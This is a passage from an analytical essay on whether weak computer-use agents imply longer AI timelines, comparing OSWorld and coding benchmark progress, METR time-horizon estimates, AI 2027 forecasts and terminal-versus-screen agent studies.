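4. Remote jobs consist of a great many skills, and a lot of them are specific to one company or one person.
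5. So AI that can do most remote work, which is roughly what these writers mean by AGI, is further off than progress in mathematics and code suggests.

### Cheap checks, or plenty of text?

Mathematics and code have several advantages, which makes it hard to say how much of AI's progress in them came from easy checking. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of his remarks, Karpathy says tasks with reliably checkable results improve fastest. But when Patel asked him earlier why AI companies earned so much of their revenue from coding, he emphasised that code is text. He said the internet is full of code and programmers already have tools that show exactly what an agent changed in a file, while nobody had built an equivalent for slides.

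Patel replied that text couldn't be the whole explanation. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models, and rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as making a transcript readable. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried many techniques to get them to write good flashcards, and failed. Both tasks involve only text, but someone has to judge the results.

| | A program can check the result | Someone has to judge the result |
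|---|---|---|
| Text | Mathematics and coding: rapid gains | Transcripts and flashcards: mediocre, by Patel's account |
| Screen | OSWorld: poor in 2024, then improving quickly | Shopping to someone's taste: hard, according to yusu |

The text row supports the sceptics, although Patel's evidence is two people's experience with their own projects. OSWorld is harder for the sceptics to explain. Scripts score all of its tasks, so the lack of an automatic check can't account for agents' poor results on it in 2024.

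A partial answer is that a script that scores a test doesn't train a model, and a developer who wants to train on such tasks needs thousands of new ones. Each OSWorld task took about three hours to build. At that rate, 8,000 training tasks would take 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of one person's work. That would be a serious obstacle for a university group but a small expense next to the billions Millidge mentions. Checks for such tasks were scarce in 2024 mainly because few people had yet paid for them.

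### Slow rollouts, sparse rewards and scarce data

The claim that computer use gives a poor training signal combines three problems, and they have different remedies.

Each rollout takes both money and time. A developer can run a thousand desktops at once and collect a thousand attempts in the time one takes, but extra machines don't make each attempt faster. If each update to the model waits for a two-hour attempt, 500 updates take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Training systems can shorten this by learning from finished attempts while others continue. A two-hour coding task causes the same delay, so only the cost of processing images is specific to computer use.

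How much sparse reward hinders training depends on how often the model succeeds. If each batch contains eight independent attempts, a model that succeeds half the time will fail all eight, and so learn nothing, in about one batch in 256. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight in about 92% of batches, wasting most of the computation. Karpathy's early project had this problem, and it recurs on long tasks because the model rarely completes them. It can ease quickly, though, because once a model succeeds occasionally, each success makes the next more likely.

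Scarce data makes the problem of sparse rewards worse. A model trained on many recordings of people using spreadsheets starts reinforcement learning with a higher success rate, so it learns more from each batch of attempts. Without such recordings, developers have to buy demonstrations or generate them with an existing model.

### Three attempts to train on the screen

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addressed all three problems with two small open models of 9 billion parameters each. The researchers assembled 8,000 desktop tasks with scripts to score them, then had stronger commercial models attempt them. For the tasks that none of these models could solve, the researchers picked a model at random for each action, which solved some of them. The small models first learned to imitate the successful attempts, which contained more than 180,000 steps.

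Lai and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, on a system that can run several thousand virtual desktops at once. Each correctly formatted action that contributed to the solution in a successful attempt earned a reward of 1, and every other action earned 0. This is the crude signal that Karpathy complained about. Scores rose for a few hundred updates, then levelled off, and the model's attempts became less and less varied. The researchers got scores rising again by pausing reinforcement learning to train the model on a varied selection of its own earlier successes.

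The better of the two agents scored 48.9% on OSWorld, six points above the o3-based Operator. Lai and colleagues attribute a 66% gain to reinforcement learning. If that gain is relative to the model's score after imitation, the earlier score was about 29%. But the agent could call functions that a language model had written for each application, so some of its score reflects an easier way of operating the applications.

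The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance, gives a diagnosis much like Patel's: recordings of people using computers are extremely costly to collect, rewards are sparse or late, and the machines used for practice crash. ByteDance soon ran out of public data, which mostly recorded what people did but not why. It asked annotators to add the reasons afterwards, but they rarely could. So it installed recording software on annotators' own computers and had them think aloud as they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, and novices worked out unfamiliar ones by trial and error.

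ByteDance then used the model to produce more data. The model attempts tasks and a check sorts the results. Good attempts become examples for fine-tuning, and weaker ones go into an earlier, broader stage of training. The retrained model then repeats the process and succeeds more often. Combined with reinforcement learning on thousands of virtual machines, this produced an agent that scored 47.5% on OSWorld, 50.6% on a Windows benchmark and 73.3% on an Android one. Its predecessor had scored 42.5% on OSWorld, according to Lai and colleagues, so all this work added five points there.

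*SCALECUA* (July 2026) aims to reduce the work of writing tasks and checks. Language models operate a live desktop, create tasks with a judge for each, and run every judge to confirm that it works. This takes fewer hours of human labour per task than OSWorld required. The system also turns the results of earlier rollouts into new tasks, and it tracks the success rate on each task so that it can concentrate attempts on those at the limit of the model's current ability. However, *SCALECUA* still limits each attempt to 50 turns, far too few for a task the length of Patel's tax return, and covers only models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

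These experiments make it hard to claim that training with verifiable rewards works only for mathematics and code. The researchers ran into every obstacle on Patel's list, but within a year of the first reasoning models they had ways to reduce each one.

### How far the training carries over

The sceptics' claim that each skill needs its own training is harder to test. ByteDance provides some evidence against it, reporting "substantial transfer from general-purpose RL to agent-specific domains". If that holds up, gains in general reasoning do improve computer use. ByteDance's agent also did well outside graphical interfaces, solving 68.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults, when given a terminal and other tools. The company takes this as a sign that its training methods transfer to other domains.

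But the result shows that the same kind of training also works on software, which is different from showing that a skill transfers. A sceptic can accept the result and still say that someone has to do the training. The agent started from a general model, so practice with menus and buttons may have contributed nothing to its programming. ByteDance's recipe even includes blending the parameters of agents specialised in different areas, which a developer might do if one agent's practice didn't improve its work in other areas enough.

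The other two projects leave a similar gap. Lai and colleagues built separate sets of functions for different Ubuntu applications and measured progress on OSWorld, which tests the same kind of programs. *SCALECUA* also stays on Ubuntu and leaves Windows and macOS to future work. An agent could improve a lot on these tests and still be unable to use an unfamiliar accounting package.

A cleaner test would train an agent on some programs and then try it on others that it had never practised or read about. Erdil and Besiroglu suggested a similar test to Patel, using a newly released video game with no guides online. ByteDance's agent reached about 60% of human level across 15 browser games, more than twice the level of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, but ByteDance had built its game environment for training on such games. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would cope with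 an unfamiliar game.

Patel's comparison with people is also less clear-cut than he suggests. yusu notes that professionals typically need months of dedicated training to earn a certification in Amazon's cloud services, so people sometimes need special training for software too. But they learn from far fewer examples than the thousands of scored tasks in these experiments, and they can use what they learn in their next job.

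### From skills to jobs, and from jobs to dates

Bricken made an argument to Patel that doesn't depend on skills carrying over. He said that even if AI progress stopped, white-collar tasks are so valuable, and data on them so easy to collect, that companies should automate them within five years. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that situation.

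They disagree about how many separate skills there are and how much it costs developers to teach each one. Automatic task-writing like that in *SCALECUA* supports Bricken's side for widely used software, where one investment serves millions of users. It helps much less with the biologist's slides, because that skill is worth little outside one lab. Personal tasks also bring back the checking problem. No script can check whether an agent chose the right brand of pasta sauce or whether a dinner was a business expense, because the answer depends on facts that only the user knows. Douglas and Bricken's imagined tax agent would ask the user about doubtful cases, which is reasonable if there are only a few.

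yusu sees a lot of value in agents well short of full automation. They could pursue the small refunds and insurance appeals that people never get round to. That could make computer use a large business without bringing AGI any closer, so commercial success would not by itself refute the sceptics.

Even if all the premises are true, they imply only that AGI is further off than progress in mathematics and code suggests, not how much further. The sceptics base their dates on other arguments. Patel's 2028 date rests on the analogy with GPT-2 and GPT-4. Karpathy said his estimate of a decade was an intuition from about 15 years in the field. Besiroglu counted big advances such as game playing, language and reasoning, and found roughly one every three years. Training computation grew at least a billionfold over the same period, and he thought that only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold increase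 was feasible before the cost became a sizeable share of world output. Barnett used a similar count to reach a more optimistic estimate of 10 to 15 years if only a few advances remain. Such counts depend heavily on how one divides up intelligence.

Erdil said his date was late partly because he saw no clear, rapid improvement in agency that he could extrapolate. He instead used a very uncertain estimate of how much computation evolution had needed. He told Barnett that a rapid rise on an agency benchmark he trusted would change his mind. OSWorld scores had already increased several-fold by the time Operator came out. Erdil could fairly object that those tasks were short, but the scores did show a measured trend in agency, which he said he couldn't find.

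## The case that computer use was only about two years behind

In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published something close to the measure of agency that Erdil wanted. METR estimated that agents could complete only very short computer-use tasks, but that the length of task they could complete was growing about as fast as in software and mathematics. If so, computer use was on the same path as coding, roughly two years behind.

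### The 50% time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating a model by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person needs. They timed people on software and research tasks ranging from one second to 16 hours. The best models' horizon on these tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

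The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models, and that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Let $p$ be the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and let $h$ be the model's horizon. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right side is zero and the chance is 50%. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta$ at 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. (Toby Ord, a philosopher, has proposed a rival curve in which the risk of failure is constant over time.)

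Researchers can estimate both $h$ and $\beta$ from results for individual tasks, but most public leaderboards give only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For these benchmarks, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* assumes that $\beta$ is about 0.6, the average on the original software tasks. It then finds the horizon at which the formula, averaged over all the benchmark's tasks, gives the model's actual score. This let METR compare nine existing benchmarks without running new experiments.

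### A worked example

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that in mid-2025 the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, where people took a median of about 112 seconds per task. Suppose every task takes people 112 seconds and the score is exactly 40%.

1. The odds of success are 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, and the natural logarithm of that is −0.405.
2. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.68, so the horizon is 0.68 of a doubling shorter than the task.
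3. The horizon is therefore 112 × 2^(−0.68), or about 70 seconds.

This simplifies METR's calculation by giving every task the same length and leaving out a correction for people's failures. If only 72.36% of people complete a task, it takes 1.38 attempts on average to complete it once, so METR divided the human times by 0.7236. That raises the human time from 112 to 155 seconds and the horizon to about 97 seconds. METR didn't apply the correction to its own software tasks, because many people failed those for reasons that don't apply to models. It notes that this may make the software horizons look short compared with the others. If so, the true gap was somewhat wider than the published one.

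### Forty to a hundred times shorter

AI time horizons on scientific questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's software tasks were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR estimated that horizons on computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

METR considered whether inaccurate clicking explained agents' poor performance, since it was the most common error in the OSWorld paper. But agents did about as badly on WebArena, where inaccurate clicking can't explain much of the failure because they could read the structure of the page as text.

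No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential, but the rates varied a lot. The horizon doubled in about three months on one mathematics contest and in about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Exponential progress at a practical skill can therefore be slow. A sceptic could reasonably have expected computer use to progress more like driving than mathematics, but on METR's estimates it progressed more like mathematics.

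A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. At the older rate of seven months each, they would take more than three years. The two-year estimate therefore assumes that the fast growth of 2024 continues. On that assumption, computer use would reach in 2027 the level that software had reached in 2025, but software would have advanced further by then.

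Someone could accept METR's whole analysis and still side with Patel in his disagreement with the Anthropic researchers about the tax return. Starting from 97 seconds in mid-2025 and doubling every four months, the horizon would be only about 37 minutes at the end of 2026, when Douglas and Bricken expected reliable agents. It would take ten and a half doublings to reach a full 40-hour week of work, which points to the start of 2029. That is slightly later than Patel's even-odds date of 2028, and even then the agent would have only a 50% chance of success, which is too unreliable for doing taxes. METR's own projection was also loose, saying only that domains where AI could replace people for seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years.

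### How much the estimate can bear

The OSWorld horizon depends on an assumed slope, $\beta$, which affects the estimated rate of growth more than the level. At a score of 40%, changing $\beta$ from 0.3 to 1.0 moves the horizon in the simple example only from 44 seconds to 85. The slope has a larger effect when the score is further from 50%. The best agent of April 2024 scored 12.24%, and its horizon would be about 1 second with the lower slope and 29 seconds with the higher one, so the same rise in scores can imply very fast or rather moderate growth.

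METR tested its shortcut on benchmarks where it had fuller data. On its software tasks, using overall scores alone changed the horizons by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true slope was much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut overestimated the growth.

Xie and colleagues published results by task length for one 2024 agent, which allow a crude check using OSWorld itself. The agent's success rate fell from about 17% on tasks under a minute to under 5% on those over three minutes. If typical lengths in these two groups were 30 and 300 seconds, the log-odds of success fell by about 0.43 per doubling of task length. That slope is shallower than the 0.6 METR assumed and would make growth faster than METR estimated. This is weak evidence because it relies on a single weak agent and guessed lengths, but it gives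 no sign that METR's assumption overstated progress in computer use.

Task length does not always predict difficulty. METR set aside benchmarks on which doubling the length barely changed the odds of success, such as video question-answering, because a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps of reasoning than one about a short video. A time horizon for computer use is meaningful only if longer screen tasks are harder because they involve more steps. OSWorld has too few long tasks to show this over a wide range. By Epoch AI's count, only 12% of its tasks need more than 20 steps and 5% need more than 50. One task, grading multiple-choice exams and entering the marks in a spreadsheet, takes 104. A one-hour horizon estimated from OSWorld would therefore be almost entirely extrapolation.

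METR stressed that its collection contained very few domains with short horizons ("just OSWorld"). It could not tell whether domains that start far behind tend to catch up or stagnate. Its list of the data it wanted next began with individual task results for OSWorld and WebArena. The leaderboards also mix different scaffolds, and some OSWorld entries use an extra small model just to find things on the screen.

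The trend lines also include only models that set a new record, so a recent stall in some domain might show up only as an absence of new points. For OSWorld, however, scores reported after METR's study help settle whether growth had stalled.

### Checking the claim of slow gains

Percentage points are a poor way to compare progress on benchmarks with different starting scores. A ten-point gain from 50% to 60% is modest, but the same gain from 89% to 99% removes almost all remaining failures. The second gain is much larger in log-odds. Log-odds also fit METR's formula, in which a fixed rise in log-odds corresponds to a fixed number of doublings of the horizon.

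The table's final scores and the starting scores for the one-year comparison come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The earlier starting scores are those of the best agent in the OSWorld paper and of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs.

| Benchmark and period | First score | Last score | Months | Gain in log-odds | Gain per month |
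|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, April 2024 to November 2025 | 12.2% | 66.3% | 19 | 2.65 | 0.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 to November 2025 | 33.4% | 80.9% | 15 | 2.13 | 0.14 |
| OSWorld, during 2025 | 24.5% | 66.3% | 12 | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| SWE-bench Verified, during 2025 | 55.0% | 80.9% | 12 | 1.24 | 0.10 |

Over the longer period, agents improved at the same rate on both benchmarks. With $\beta$ at 0.6, a gain of 0.14 a month means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate for software. During 2025, when computer use got its reputation for slow progress, it gained more than coding did. The gap is wider if coding is measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 had reached by the start of the year, because coding then gained only 0.04 a month.

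The match to two decimal places is partly luck, because the rates depend on which scores and dates are used. The coding rate falls to 0.13 if the count starts in June 2024, when the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, two months before OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified. For OSWorld, Epoch AI later raised the final score to 72.6%, which would make the monthly rate about 0.15. Starting from the best screenshot-only agent of 2024, which scored 5.80%, would make it 0.18, although scores that low are hard to interpret on a test where an agent could score 8.1% by giving up on every task.

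The July 2025 revision of OSWorld is a larger problem, since the first and last scores come from different versions of the tasks. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post that compares the scenario with actual events, gives scores on both versions for two agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28% to 36%, and Operator fell from 38% to 31%. Each shift is between 0.3 and 0.4 in log-odds, or two to three months of progress at the average rate. Other settings changed too, so the revision may not have caused all of either shift. An error of that size is too small to account for the steady improvement over 19 months.

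Some problems in the coding benchmark are broken, and Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the benchmark. If the highest achievable score is about 90%, agents were closer to the top than the raw figures suggest, and the coding rate rises to about 0.18. But a commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) pointed to research suggesting that models partly remember the answers from their training data, which would mean the real gains in coding were smaller.

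Agents can do much of OSWorld through a terminal or scripts, so some of the gain may come from better coding rather than better use of the screen. The two trends would then match partly because both reflect coding skill. This is the most serious objection to the comparison, and adjusting the dates or starting scores doesn't remove it.

Even so, the log-odds give no support to the claim that computer use improved more slowly than coding.

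### What *AI 2027* predicted

The best-known short-timelines scenario, *AI 2027*, already included the contrast between weak personal assistants and stronger coding agents that sceptics cited against short timelines. Published in April 2025, it calls its chapter on the middle of that year "Stumbling Agents". In that chapter, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them. Meanwhile, agents for coding and research begin to change those professions.

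Agents in the scenario would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, compared with 38% for Operator and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert. Agent-1, the leading company's model in early 2026, would score 80%. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, agents would score 85% in mid-2025.

By mid-July, the computer-use forecast looked badly wrong. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* put the best OSWorld score at 45.2%, a gain of seven points since April. The scenario had forecast a gain of 27. The best coding score was ten points short of its target. A co-author of the scenario replied that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August. He agreed that the results should move people towards slightly longer timelines, but thought the post concluded too much from a few early data points.

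Ten weeks later, on September 29, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on the revised OSWorld, *Checking in on AI-2027* reports. A GPT-5 agent called Agent S3 reached 70% on October 3 by making ten attempts at each task and picking the best. This method costs more and would be awkward in real use, because an agent buying groceries, for example, can't place ten orders and keep only one.

The scenario predicted a score of 65% by the end of August, about five months after its publication. Agent S3 passed that mark after six months, roughly 0.8 of the predicted pace. If its result doesn't count because it used multiple attempts, agents first met the target in November, with a score of 66.3%, and the pace was about 0.65. Agents did not reach the coding target in 2025.

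In February 2026 the forecasters assessed their own record in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They judged that, through the end of 2025, progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They graded their description of computer-using assistants as correct, including the prediction that the products would struggle to find users. As evidence they cited ChatGPT agent, whose launch page showed it booking a trip on Expedia.

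In their written discussion, they call progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow, with a best score of 74.5% by the deadline, and say that AI had sped up AI research less than they had forecast. They don't single out OSWorld. AI Futures Project also reports that its timelines had lengthened over 2025, but computer use isn't among the reasons it discusses.

AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, also surveyed a broader group of forecasters. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 60% on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding. The actual OSWorld result was 66.3%, later corrected to 72.6%, and the SWE-bench Verified result was 80.9%. Most respondents expected AI to advance quickly, yet they underestimated computer use while overestimating coding. Epoch AI says that those with low OSWorld forecasts tended to think the benchmark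 required visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch considers this argument overstated, because so much of the test doesn't require the graphical interface.

### Clean tasks and messy work

A sceptic can accept all of these scores and deny that they are good evidence of how well agents would do office work. Erdil's disagreement with Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, is largely of this kind. Epoch AI explains that people with longer timelines need not expect slower progress on benchmarks, since they may think that benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close general AI is. The survey fits this account, since respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later forecast the benchmarks about equally well.

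METR's findings give the sceptic some support. Its software tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their measured performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The human times are also those of someone with little background knowledge, such as a new contractor. An employee who knows the company's systems and customers would often finish sooner. yusu and Patel think this background knowledge is a large part of what agents lack.

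METR also points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always inexpensive to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Both points apply to OSWorld as much as to SWE-bench. Scripts score both benchmarks, so their matching rates of improvement may show only that training works on tasks that a script can score, which is the sceptics' first premise.

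The size of the problem depends on whether real work trails benchmarks by a constant factor or improves at a slower rate, and METR says it doesn't know which. If agents' horizon on messy screen work is a tenth of their horizon on OSWorld, and both double every four months, real work is just over three doublings behind, so the sceptic can claim a delay of about 13 months. If the horizon on messy work doubles only every eight months, it grows 8-fold in two years while the benchmark horizon grows 64-fold, so the gap widens from tenfold to eightyfold and keeps growing.

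The 2025 scores don't show whether computer use is following the same path as coding or improving only where answers are easy to check. OSWorld scores should keep rising in either case. The two cases differ in whether agents will also improve on tasks that no script can score, and on live websites and company software that nobody has turned into a training environment.

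## The case that short timelines do not depend on screen control

Weak screen control is evidence against short timelines only if they depend on it, and there are two arguments that they don't. The first is that agents can use most software through code, so their clumsiness with a mouse matters little. The second is that many forecasts of short timelines are based on AI automating coding and AI research, which people do mostly in text.

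### Reaching software without clicking

Many programs offer an application programming interface, or API, a set of commands that other programs can use to request data or actions. An agent that writes code can call the API, edit the program's files or run a terminal command without having to find a button on the screen.

The title of Lee's article calls computer-use agents a dead end. Lee objected that sending an agent to a website is no better for the user than visiting it, and he predicted that users would find such agents "a confusing and clumsy interface with no obvious benefits". He did not base this objection on the flaws he found in his grocery trial.

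Lee's argument is about demand, and it fits shoppers better than employers. A shopper is choosing between spending four minutes on a website and supervising an agent there. An employer who hands over a whole job doesn't care how the work looks on screen. AI companies were buying large numbers of practice environments for computer use in 2025, so low demand had not led them to neglect the skill, and Lee's argument doesn't help to explain the slow progress.

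Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. This estimate bears more directly on the practical argument. One reviewer sorted every task, and a second checked a sample. Installing an extension in VS Code from a saved file, for example, takes several clicks or one command. An agent that relies on scripts may still have to look at the screen, for instance to find out which spreadsheet the user has open.

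Agents used code as a shortcut even when their scaffold had no code tool. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, in such a scaffold, install two Python packages to collect contact details from documents into a table. On the official leaderboard, agents with code tools scored considerably higher than those without.

By the same figures, code replaces little of the clicking in about 55% of the tasks. OSWorld may also overstate how well scripts work elsewhere, since most of its programs are free and use open file formats, while a company's own systems are often harder for scripts to access.

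### Mixed agents and click-only agents in 2026

The most favourable evidence comes from business software. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks across three platforms: ServiceNow (internal company requests), GitLab (code hosting) and ERPNext (business management). One agent worked through a browser. Another had only a terminal and a file system, and wrote code to call the platforms' APIs.

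| Model | Browser agent: success | Cost per task | Terminal agent: success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | $3.29 | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | $3.97 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | $0.43 | 73.5% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | $0.69 | 77.5% | $0.09 |

For three of the four models, using the terminal barely changed the success rate but cut the cost by more than half. One task was to order an iPad. The browser agent reached the catalogue page and got lost in a page embedded in it. The terminal agent sent its request to several wrong addresses, got errors, and kept trying until one worked.

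The result has limits. On GitLab, the browser agent did better with every model, by roughly 2 to 10 points. A third kind of agent, which could call only functions from a ready-made list, completed 33% to 39% of the tasks and often failed because the list lacked a function it needed. In the iPad task, it found the item but had no function for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead. The commands a program offers agents therefore have to cover the whole task. Bechard and colleagues, who work for ServiceNow, also chose platforms with extensive APIs, so their results don't show how much business software has them.

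Desktop software is a harder test. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a successor to the original benchmark, has 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 three ways to act on these tasks: code, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The model completed 35.2% of the tasks in full, compared with 31.4% in the standard screen-based scaffold, and cost 20% less. The gap is about four tasks, and other differences between the scaffolds may explain some of it, because the 31.4% figure comes from the official leaderboard, not a matched run.

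Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld without screenshots or a mouse. The score barely changed (66.1%, against 65.6% with everything available), although the agent needed 12% more steps. Removing the accessibility tree instead lowered the score by 2.8 points.

GPT-5.4 could therefore work without seeing the screen and avoid the misplaced clicks that much of the 2024 discussion concerned. It still used the graphical interface, pressing the same buttons and filling in the same fields through the tree, but it picked them by name instead of position. That removes the problem of grounding, but the agent still has to know which menu holds a setting and what a form requires. A model that clicks well has less need of the tree. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same choice, used screenshots and the mouse for 94% of its desktop calls and scored 71.6%.

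Models also have to learn when code is the better choice. *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a code tool to an ordinary open model barely changed its score on the revised OSWorld, from 46.6% to 46.5%. After training on examples that mixed code and clicking, the model scored 62.8% with the tool and 52.1% without it.

The ten-point difference probably overstates the value of code, because the model had learned to rely on a tool that the researchers then took away. In a closer comparison, they trained one copy on 10,000 examples of clicking alone and another on 10,000 mixed examples, then gave both the code tool for the test. The click-trained copy scored 57.6% and the mixed one 60.6%. More code wasn't always better. A standard form of reinforcement learning raised the share of code actions from 28% to 40%, and success fell by about two points. A corrected version,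 which stopped long pieces of code from dominating the training signal, kept the share at 26% and increased success to 66.4%.

Together, these experiments give the practical argument moderate support. Code makes agents cheaper and usually somewhat better. But even with a way around clicking, Claude Opus 5 left about two thirds of the long workflows unfinished, which suggests that clicking was not the main obstacle.

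### Software with no other way in

Much office work is done in software that has no API, or none that employees are allowed to use. A clerk can open the payroll system in a browser, but her employer is unlikely to give her or her agent direct access to the database behind it.

*OSWORLD 2.0* includes a task of this kind, filing an expense claim in an old reimbursement portal. The agent has to read the company's guide, find receipts in email and charges in a bank account, get the employee's details from an earlier report, and notice a new email that changes the claim. Code can help with the receipts, but the agent has to submit the claim through the portal.

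On the benchmark, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, APIs and files. It did well on tasks with structured interfaces and worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between code and the interface, and kept track of on-screen information more reliably. This evidence is only suggestive, because each model was run once and the models differ in many other ways. But developers who favour code report the same weakness. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports that terminal agents can't handle operations that depend on what the screen shows, while agents that click are slow at repetitive batch work. Even in *CUAWright* (2026), where a terminal command is the agent's only primary action, the agent can fall back on controlling the interface.

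Editing a file directly instead of through its program can also go wrong. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to standardise a document's headings. It changed the file's underlying code until the headings looked right, but scored zero because the task required it to apply the styles through LibreOffice. Many users wouldn't care how the headings were changed, so this failure is partly an artefact of the grading. A second failure is harder to dismiss, because an agent tried to repair a spreadsheet in the same way and the formula errors were still there when the file was reopened.

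I know of no good estimate of how much work can be done only through a graphical interface. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, have graphical software listed as the main tool. This is only a rough indication, because the benchmark's makers chose the tasks, and scripts may still be able to do part of a task whose main tool is graphical.

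The share of work that requires screen control could also shrink. Coding agents make it cheaper to write an API for an old system, or to replace the system. Whoever controls the software still has to decide to do this, so it will probably happen quickly for popular products and slowly for an old portal that one department depends on.

### Forecasts that run through coding

The strategic argument avoids most of this because its forecasts are about AI research, not office work in general. Epoch AI points out that the time-horizon forecast behind *AI 2027* is for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which the forecasters define as a system that can do "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", only much faster and more cheaply. A system could meet this definition without being able to book a flight or file an expense claim.

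Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) has the same focus. Its author raised their probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. The author also made a large update on big programming tasks that are easy to check, and expected AI systems to reach a 50% time horizon of years to decades on some of them by the end of 2026.

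AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) predicted that automation of their work would begin with programming. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and the difficulties they raised were reasoning, novelty and reliability. They were interviewed before Anthropic released its first computer-use agent, so their views are weak evidence about how much screen control matters. But their answers do suggest that people who do this work see its hard parts as something other than screen control.

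This argument is sufficient if "short timelines" means automated AI research, but if it means AI that can do most remote jobs, the automated researchers must also solve computer use quickly. The *AI 2027* forecaster who replied to Patel expected them to solve the remaining problems within a year.

This is plausible for common software, because building practice tasks and scripts to check them is programming, and language models were already doing some of it by mid-2026. Automated researchers would still have to run the practice attempts, which takes time and machines. They would also have no obvious way to practise on a private company system that its owner hadn't opened to them. So the extra step is much easier to believe for spreadsheets and web shops than for every job in an economy.

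### The slowest part of the work

The sceptics' best reply to both arguments is about bottlenecks. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours' worth of it ten times faster but can't help with the other 20. The 80 hours shrink to 8, the 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 hours. It is about 3.6 times faster, not ten times. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor $k$, the overall speed-up is

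$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

Improvements in coding agents speed up a project less and less if the rest of the work takes as long as before. If coding takes 80 hours of a 100-hour project, doing it instantly would still leave 20 hours of work, so the project could be at most five times faster.

How much poor screen control slows an organization depends on how much of its work needs a graphical interface. If researchers at an AI company spend 2 hours in every 100 on such work, and everything else becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 11.8 hours, a speed-up of about 8.5 times. On these invented figures, poor screen control barely slows AI research, though it could greatly slow a payroll department.

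AI research may have other bottlenecks. Epoch AI describes the computing power needed for experiments as a crucial point of disagreement about timelines. If 20 of the 100 hours are spent waiting for experiments, the speedup is again limited to five times, however well the agent controls a screen.

The calculation also assumes that the remaining work takes as long as before and delays other work as much as before. A company could assign more people to the clicking, or reorganise so that less of the other work has to wait for it. Either change would speed up the project without automating the clicking, which matters for a forecast about the speed of research but not for one about replacing workers.

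METR applied the same reasoning in its comparison of domains, writing that the date and speed of automation in both AI research and the wider economy will probably depend on "the rate of progress on the last skills to be automated". Computer use was an obvious candidate because it had the shortest horizons among the benchmarks METR examined. But the last skill to be automated may be one that nobody is measuring. METR noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, use skills that those benchmarks mostly leave out.

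### Why ten-minute tasks remained

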